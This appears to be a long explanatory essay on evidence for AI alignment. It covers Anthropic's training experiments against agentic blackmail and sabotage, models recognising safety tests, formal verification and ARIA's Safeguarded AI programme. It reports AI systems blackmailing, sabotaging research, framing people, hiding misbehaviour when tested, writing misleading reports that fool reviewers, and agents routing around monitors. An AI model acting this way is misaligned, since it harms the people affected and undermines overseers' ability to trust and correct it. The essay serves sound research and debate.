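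The team considered three explanations. The rewards in post-training might have accidentally encouraged this behaviour, it might have been a side effect of training the model in other skills, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training. The team came to favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act. Pre-training had included plenty of science fiction in which AIs turn on people, and the team suspects that the model treated the test as the start of such a story. In one of the tests, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. The team also ran a reduced version of the safety training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which is more consistent with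 the training failing to address the problem than with the training causing it.

To find a way to reduce misbehaviour, researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Sonnet 4 had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have read about them. Without extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

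Claude generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, and the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. This only brought the rate down to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts made the same choices but said more about its ethical reasons. Training on the best set brought the rate down to about 3%.

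Another set of examples looked quite different from the tests. Here a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attackers are moving faster than the analysts. The AI declines to name a threshold. It recommends finding out why an earlier automated response blacked out thousands of homes, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and reversible. This advice worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with a small fraction of the text. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one.)

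| Extra training given to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

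The experiments show that examples containing reasons worked better than examples without them, which is a narrower result than the study's title suggests, namely that the model learned the reasons for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that they lack a full explanation for several of their findings. Still, their work went roughly as the engineering view would predict. They got from 22% to about 1% without a definition of blackmail or a theory of agency, and they found that their first idea, which had sounded reasonable, worked poorly.

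### What carried over to other situations

The more important question was whether the models had improved in general or only on these tests, so the researchers ran an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment on their experimental models. The models trained on near-copies of the tests did not improve, while the model trained on giving advice did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour. Released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

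Training on near-copies of a test is therefore worse than merely ineffective. It leaves most of the problem in place and removes the warning.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning. A group in the Anthropic Fellows Program, led by Chloe Li, got similar results on two other models. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, training on explanatory documents before training on examples cut misbehaviour from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in the other. The group did not test whether this effect survives reinforcement learning.

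OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations resembling the documents, but the effect tended to vanish after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones. These results may differ from Anthropic's because of the later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used environments aimed at harmlessness, which could be expected to reinforce a good start, whereas OpenAI's was training in reasoning. The models and the documents also differed, so nobody can yet say which difference matters.

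The tests themselves may also be unreliable, because models can recognise them. Neel Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to have solved alignment, with a score of 0% misaligned, until Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that it had recognised when it was being tested. *AI safety tests have a new problem*, published by The Decoder, describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail someone in a test and gave ethical reasons. It wrote nothing about being tested, but a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context". Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these findings make those scores weaker evidence than they look.

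Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the study, in which one kind of training generalised and another did not. But Lindsey was writing from inside the same company, after several newer models, which suggests that the success with advice is not yet typical. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up their rule-breaking.

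### More is different

The main objection to this case is that much more capable systems may behave differently. Jacob Steinhardt, who had also helped write *Concrete Problems*, developed it in the essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He took the title from the physicist Philip Anderson, who had argued that large collections of simple things can behave in ways that small ones do not. For example, enough uranium packed closely together produces a chain reaction, while a small amount does not. Machine learning has had similar surprises. GPT-3, a much larger version of an earlier OpenAI language model, could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that.

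Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced systems. He thought most machine learning researchers underrated the philosophical approach. His argument is awkward for engineers because it uses their own kind of evidence. He treats the record of machine learning as a reason to expect some future behaviour that current trends do not reveal.

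People worry most about models that behave well for the wrong reason. Developers can penalise a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, but Christiano points out that this may teach it to avoid penalties, including by avoiding detection. A model whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned. Training would then reward it and make it more capable without correcting its goal. A weak model with such a goal would reveal it, but a stronger one might not, so test results could improve steadily until they were no longer evidence of alignment.

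People who work on current models disagree about how well aligned those models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) thought most language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose write-ups persuade reviewers that unfinished work is finished. These write-ups sometimes fooled even AI reviewers explicitly told to look for that kind of cheating.

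### What the replies cover

One reply is to test in stages. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as arguing that "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". A developer tests each model, releases it to a limited group, watches what it does and strengthens the safeguards before building the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes checks during training as well, where signs of misbehaviour can lead the company to change or pause a run. This works for any fault that appears while people can still contain it. For instance, if models try sabotage while they are still clumsy, somebody will probably catch one, but the approach fails if they become good at concealment before they try.

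Researchers can also measure trends across models of different sizes, because a change that looks sudden may have been visible earlier with a better measure. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts ($0.5^{10}$). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. The ability would seem to appear suddenly if researchers counted only finished tasks, but measuring accuracy per step would have shown the earlier improvement.

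This helps only with abilities and faults that researchers have thought to measure. It is also harder for alignment than for skill, because changes in the model can affect how well a test works. OpenAI notes that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A falling rate of blackmail across generations could therefore mean that models have better values or that they are better at recognizing tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as they added documents, up to 350 million tokens, but they had no systematic evidence about what happens as the model becomes more capable.

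The remaining reply is that people will revise their methods as systems change, and the blackmail study is a good example. Safety training based on conversations had worked while people mostly used models for conversation. It failed when models began to act through tools, and Anthropic changed it. But Anthropic made the change after the failure, and that was acceptable because Kyle, the blackmail target, was fictional.

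Steinhardt partly supports these replies. In a later essay in the series, he argues that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even past abrupt changes, provided researchers think about what might stop a particular finding from holding. Christiano is more doubtful that watching methods fail would show anyone how to replace them. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI. For that reason he has gone back to running the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group that he regards as a backup plan. His estimate still supports the engineering view, since it leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in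 principle work until broadly superhuman AI, but he thinks it fairly likely that developers would apply them too badly for that to help.

The replies are strong when faults appear early, happen often, look wrong to a reviewer and leave people able to try again. Reward hacking in a coding assistant fits this description, as did the blackmail. The replies are weak when a model behaves well because it recognises tests, or when a fault is so rare that no test triggers it. They have no force if the first serious failure disables the people who would have learned from it.

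### How much a clean test can support

Rare faults are a problem even for a completely honest model, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each task and the testers try $n$ independent tasks. The chance that they see no misbehaviour at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests falls to 5% when the failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$. A thousand clean tests therefore give reasonable confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model handling a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both.

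Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment needs different standards of evidence from the rest of AI for this sort of reason. Most AI researchers want to show what a system can do, so a 99.9% success rate is excellent, but alignment researchers want to show what a system will not do, so they care about the remaining 0.1%. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight hour. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating that rate through flying alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years. Navaie does not propose a number for AI, because nobody has the base rates to calculate one, but thinks a safety claim should need stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

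Developers can find rare faults much faster by searching for them than by testing at random. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for situations in which a model misbehaves, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. But a search that finds nothing gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how much of the range of possible situations it covered. OpenAI also studies its models in real work, which avoids artificial tests but reveals only the faults that its monitors can recognise. These methods are better together than any one alone, but OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

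Experiments are best at supporting comparisons. For Sonnet 4, there is fairly strong evidence that advice worked better than near-copies of the tests in three scenarios and one broader assessment. With enough monitoring, a developer can also say that a familiar kind of failure is rare in a familiar kind of use. It is much harder to establish that a model will never take catastrophic action on its own, and Navaie holds that no finite set of tests could do so for a general-purpose system. Kutasov and colleagues write that their auditing methods cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take such action.

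Even the modest claims would be more secure if others checked them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample the true share of checked papers could be as high as 28%. Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to replicate their work. OpenAI's experiment with documents tested a closely related idea and found little lasting effect, but it used a different model and different texts, so it is not a replication.

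## The case for relying only on what can be formally verified

If no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose AI will never cause a catastrophe, people could refuse to run any powerful system that has only passed tests. The engineer who certifies warehouse robots already works this way, and some researchers want a similar rule for powerful AI in general. Their rule would limit what anyone may deploy, while the restriction claim concerns only what safety researchers should study.

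Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, take the strictest position. They want powerful AI to consist only of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a mathematical proof that running it will meet a specification. Computer chips would check these proofs and run only programs with valid ones. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would make similar checks. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design software, the synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to work.

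They expect that the deployed code will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn those methods into ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy version in which a network learned to add numbers from examples, an automated tool extracted Python code from it, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Addition is an unusually favourable case, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer. Tegmark thinks it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell medicines without them.

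The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python proof checker that can handle all of mainstream mathematics. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. There are about a trillion strings of 40 binary symbols, but only about two million candidates if the task can be split into two separate searches for 20 symbols each. People can leave this search to an AI they do not trust, because a deceptive AI might withhold a proof but could not get a false one past a correct checker.

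Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof would be enough. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be some way to violate its safety, which a powerful adversary may well find. This inference is reasonable for a machine with finitely many states, since a proof could go through them one by one. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the machine is unsafe.

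### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, defend a more flexible version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They point out that society already expects aircraft and nuclear power plants to pass rigorous safety certification, and want developers of AI above some threshold of risk or capability to meet the same standard. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

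"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of quantities in the world model. For instance, the specification "no one is injured" can be used only if the model includes people and some definition of injury. The verifier takes the model, the specification and the AI system (or one of its proposed actions) and tries to establish that the AI meets the specification. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate that other people can check.

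The AI itself can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its behaviour or its individual outputs are safe. In simplified form, the guarantee is

$$\Pr_w(\text{the AI violates the specification}) \le p \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W$$

where $W$ is the set of ways in which the model allows the world to behave, and $p$ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. A complete proof of safety is the case where $p$ is zero.

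The formula can represent two kinds of uncertainty. If the modellers know the odds of an event, such as a sensor failing, they put those odds into each $w$. If they do not, they can include every possibility as a separate $w$ and require the AI to be safe in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The designers of a self-driving car cannot predict what a pedestrian will do, but they can list the possibilities and check the car against each. However, a very long list may leave no acceptable action. If the car had to allow for every pedestrian leaping into the road, for example, it could hardly drive at all.

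Writing the specification can be harder than writing the model. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Forbidding only advice the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm might work until a capable system starts optimising against it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. This is true, but not all of those approaches promise a guarantee.

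### A proof about a heated room

The temperature of a room is simple enough to show how the parts fit together. Let $x(t)$ be the number of degrees above the target in hour $t$. According to the world model, the next temperature depends on the present one, the controller's correction $a(t)$ and a disturbance $u(t)$ from the weather:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t) + u(t), \qquad -1 \le u(t) \le 1$$

The specification is that $x$ must always stay between −3 and 3. Suppose a trained controller always corrects half of the error, so that $a(t) = -0.5x(t)$. Then the whole system follows

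$$x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)$$

To prove that the controller is safe, suppose $x(t)$ is between −2 and 2. Half of it is between −1 and 1, and adding a disturbance between −1 and 1 gives a result between −2 and 2. A room that starts in this range is therefore still in it an hour later and, by the same argument, at every hour after that. Since the range lies inside the safe range of −3 to 3, the controller meets its specification.

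The range from −2 to 2 is the certificate. The verifier only has to check that every value in the range is safe and that no single step leads out of it. This covers infinitely many weather sequences, which no set of trials could do.

Suppose someone leaves a window open in a storm and the real disturbance reaches 2. If $x$ is at 2, the next value is $0.5 \times 2 + 2 = 3$, at the edge of the safe range. An hour later it is $0.5 \times 3 + 2 = 3.5$, which is outside that range. The proof contains no error, but its assumption about the weather was false, and checking the proof could not have revealed that.

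The designers could have cautiously assumed a larger limit on the disturbance and still proved that the room was safe. If the disturbance never exceeds $d$, the same reasoning gives a range from $-2d$ to $2d$, so they could have proved safety for any $d$ up to 1.5, but not for 2.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and having a backup ready in case the world model is wrong. After the first hour of the storm, a monitor could calculate that the disturbance had been 2 and switch to a more expensive controller that corrects the whole error, with $a(t) = -x(t)$. The next value of $x$ would equal the disturbance, at most 2, and the room would stay safe. But this works only if the monitor has time to react. A disturbance of 3 would have taken the room straight from 2 to 4 before the monitor had anything to detect.

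The guarantee itself can also include uncertainty about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system with a proof of safety over $n$ steps will actually be safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 0.1% chance of error per hour, this lower bound is about 97.6% over a day but only 37% over 1,000 hours, or roughly six weeks. Estimating $\varepsilon$ still requires observations of the real world.

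### What proofs did for compilers and servers

Programmers have used machine-checked proofs on real software long enough for others to look for bugs in the results. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, provide some of the best evidence. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof, covering most of its code, that the translated program behaves as the original should.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues described a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. In early tests this included CompCert, a formally verified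 compiler, but its wrong-code errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. They found no bugs in its verified middle section, where all the other compilers had them, after about six years of processor time.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked at a harder kind of program, the distributed system, which runs on several computers that have to coordinate even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Three research groups had built IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of these systems and found 16 bugs. Some made servers crash or send wrong results to clients, and others invalidated the systems' guarantees.

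The location of the bugs matters more than the number. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) quoted the study's finding that all of them lay where verified parts met other components. They were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", ordinary code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and they contrasted this with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in a reply with the same title, objected that the fair comparison is with systems on which people had spent the same resources using other methods. He asked which method gives the most reliable software for a given budget,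 and the study does not show this.

Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a specification can itself be wrong because it guarantees too little or too much. Their example is a guarantee that the system carries out a request at most once. A bank's program could meet a specification that lacks this guarantee and still pay twice when a customer resends a payment because no confirmation arrived.

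The proofs seem to have been very effective against the errors they covered, and people found the remaining errors by reading and testing. This is good evidence for using formal verification but rather poor evidence for relying on it alone. These programs were also favourable cases. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of a program, which people can define exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI.

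### Mars landers and unknown viruses

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a defective transistor might stop the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%. He adds that engineers also model bridges and other physical structures, but they treat the results as estimates of how likely the structures are to fail, not as guarantees.

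The threats that worry people most are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving an unfamiliar DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. In 2024, a team at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

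A buyer would also have to know that a proof applied to the machine in front of them. Dickson asks how anyone could tell that a DNA synthesiser's circuits match the ones in its proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. A person using a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and they, like Tegmark, want to extend the proofs to the sensors and chips and use devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

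A commenter on Dickson's essay thought his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims was somewhat reasonable, but that he had wrongly treated the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as the same. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest some much narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make specific pathogens. A manufacturer could come much closer to that guarantee by checking orders against a list, without simulating a human body. But it would not cover a new virus designed by an AI, which is one of the main reasons people worry about AI and biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious system that would keep the risk from any given sequence below a set bound, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

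Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every safety method depends on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, because outsiders can then challenge those assumptions. The second is that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier needs a model that holds for everything the AI might do.

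Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and supports a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio that includes testing, and they expect partial successes such as secure software to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. This puts them closer to their critics than to Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path" position.

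Dickson predicted that better AI would help with proofs much more than with models and specifications. AI systems have since begun to prove open problems in mathematics, so the first half of his prediction looks right. Some early evidence for the second half comes from AI agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of ordinary English in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language. If a translation is wrong, a verifier can still produce a valid proof, but of something other than what was intended.

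Dantas and colleagues also found that blocking dangerous actions one at a time may not make a whole task safe. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review gives most of the field's main findings its lowest rating for certainty, since each rests on only one or two studies. The numbers may change a lot, particularly as models improve.

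### What the impossibility results rule out

Several recent papers argue that verifying alignment is impossible even in theory. They usually start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a checker could correctly decide whether any given program is safe. Adding an unsafe last line to a harmless program that may never finish creates a new program that is unsafe exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore be used to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

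In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) builds on this result. He proves that no algorithm for certifying highly expressive AI systems can be at once infallible, complete (approving every safe system) and fast enough to use. He also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will remain safe after it modifies itself. He argues that having one AI supervise another does not help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would raise the same problem. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists five barriers, including finding a safe system and checking it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites further results showing that verifying even simple properties of some neural networks can take impractically long in the worst case.

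These theorems concern procedures that must work for every system, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro need a proof only for each system someone wants to run. The three-line proof about the heated room was possible despite Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, and Großmann says that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. A gatekeeper can stay infallible and reasonably fast by giving up completeness and rejecting any system without a proof, even a safe one.

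The same answer works for self-modification, since each new version would need its own proof before it could run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes again. The drawback is that a gatekeeper might reject almost every system that anyone wants to use. No theorem establishes how often this would happen, because it depends on which systems people build and how good they become at proving things about them. Großmann's other objection, that even a successful guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, is harder to answer. He considers an accurate enough model a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

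### How ARIA changed course

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was for a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help to build the model and search for the proofs, and people would audit the model.

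Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to answer an objection. One part would create tools for writing models and specifications, to answer the objection that real-world safety can't be formally specified. Another would use machine learning to train a controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified ones, because sceptics doubted that such systems could compete. The last would apply the result to a problem such as balancing an electricity grid, to show that organisations would use it. He hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He thought they might agree if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

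In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning award, £18 million intended for a single non-profit organisation, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities that the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it, and he thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA later dropped the planned next round of work on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

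Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient. AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it, and she wants other AI agents to produce formal proofs at a similar pace. The aim is to verify what AI produces, including code, chip designs and control systems.

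The plan has a precedent in HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI will change this. Dalrymple suggested demonstrating the approach with a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026 ARIA also invited bids from teams to attack verified systems and test whether the guarantees hold, which is sensible given where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

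ARIA has in effect conceded that it cannot count on a gatekeeper standing between powerful AI and the world. A rule against unverified AI protects people only if nearly everyone who can build such AI follows it. A verified firewall can still protect a water system from an attacker using unverified AI, although it does not make that AI safe. Cancelling the machine-learning award also removed the main planned answer to the objection that provably safe AI would not be competitive.

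ARIA has kept the idea that people need not trust the AI that wrote a piece of software if they can check a proof about it. Under Ammann's plan, people then have to place more trust in the specification and its assumptions, and audit both carefully. She wants AI to help write and examine these too, but an unreliable AI could leave a gap that the auditors miss. She therefore acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

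## The case for using formal models alongside engineering

Dalrymple and his colleagues need a formal model accurate enough to support a guarantee about a particular system. Other researchers use models for a less demanding purpose, to work out how very capable AI would probably behave, and expect engineers to keep building and testing in the meantime. Such a forecast can help engineers at any stage of their work, so this use of models doesn't depend on the restriction claim or the ordering claim.

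Cole Wyeth describes his research this way in *Modeling versus Implementation*, and contrasts it with the work of theorists who hope to eventually run their theories as code. Abram Demski wants to implement a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best in advance instead of making a new decision after each observation. Vanessa Kosoy wants to implement an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may describe only part of the world.

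Theorists with that aim must end up with a program that runs and can compete with other designs. A modeller only needs a model that resembles future systems in the respects that matter for the question. Wyeth thinks AIXI, which is uncertain about the world but has unlimited computing power, is a roughly right model of an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. For agents of similar intelligence trying to predict each other, he prefers models based on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. He doubts that a single theory of agency could cover every case, partly because agents keep figuring things out and may incorporate what they learn into how they reason.

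### From exact code to an ideal agent

A commenter on Wyeth's post saw the difference between modelling and implementation as a matter of degree, and described a range with four steps:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in the AI, and may even verify the code. The proof about the heated room would belong here if the controller's software computed exactly the rule in the proof.
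2. They prove theorems about an algorithm that someone could run in principle but that is impractical, and they write code that stays very close to it. For a small board game, the theorem might concern a program that searches every line of play. The real program could use alpha-beta pruning, as Deep Blue did, and a short argument would show that it still finds an equally good move.
3. They write an algorithm that the idealised one merely inspired. The commenter's example is Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation, and DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. Under certain conditions the table provably converges on the right values, but that proof does not cover the network.
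4. They study something like AIXI, which nobody can run and which bears little direct resemblance to the code in any real AI, but which may still share some of its properties.

The commenter added that, besides the distance from the code, it matters how good the evidence for the formal statement is and how well the model's assumptions are justified. The evidence can range from a proof to a long, unsuccessful attempt to refute the statement. A flawless proof about AIXI does not make up for a poor argument that real systems resemble AIXI.

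For safety, the commenter wanted models as close to the exact code as possible, but thought more distant models could still demonstrate dangers, help check whether a theory was going in the right direction, and serve as a backup plan. One reply agreed but called it unrealistic to do better than the last two steps, which drew a joking offer to try.

One way to stay near the exact end while using a trained network is to design the rest of the program so that the guarantee holds whatever the network does. The commenter suggested that the network could attach a certificate to each suggestion, or that theorists could aim for the modest guarantee that the whole system never does worse than doing nothing. The search algorithm LevinTS works this way, although its guarantee concerns search effort, not safety. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* contrasts it with the search algorithm behind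 AlphaGo, which has no such guarantee when applied to single-player problems. In LevinTS, a trained network assigns a probability to each move. The search examines at most roughly as many positions as the length of a solution divided by the probability the network gives that whole sequence of moves. If a solution takes ten moves and the network gives each correct move a probability of 80%, the limit is about 100 positions. If the network can only guess evenly among four moves, the guarantee still holds, but the limit rises to around ten million.

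### Exploratory engineering

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed predicting the hazards of whole classes of future agents from their mathematical structure, as a complement to formal methods and testing.

They took the name from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that known physical law allows but nobody can build yet. In 1959, for example, Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics would let someone write an entire encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

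Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they extend the idea a bit beyond Drexler's definition. The difference is important because every device obeys the laws of physics, but no law makes an AI behave like AIXI. Their example from computer security is a closer precedent. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it is given to process. He gave security researchers something useful to work on without having to predict the design of any later computer.

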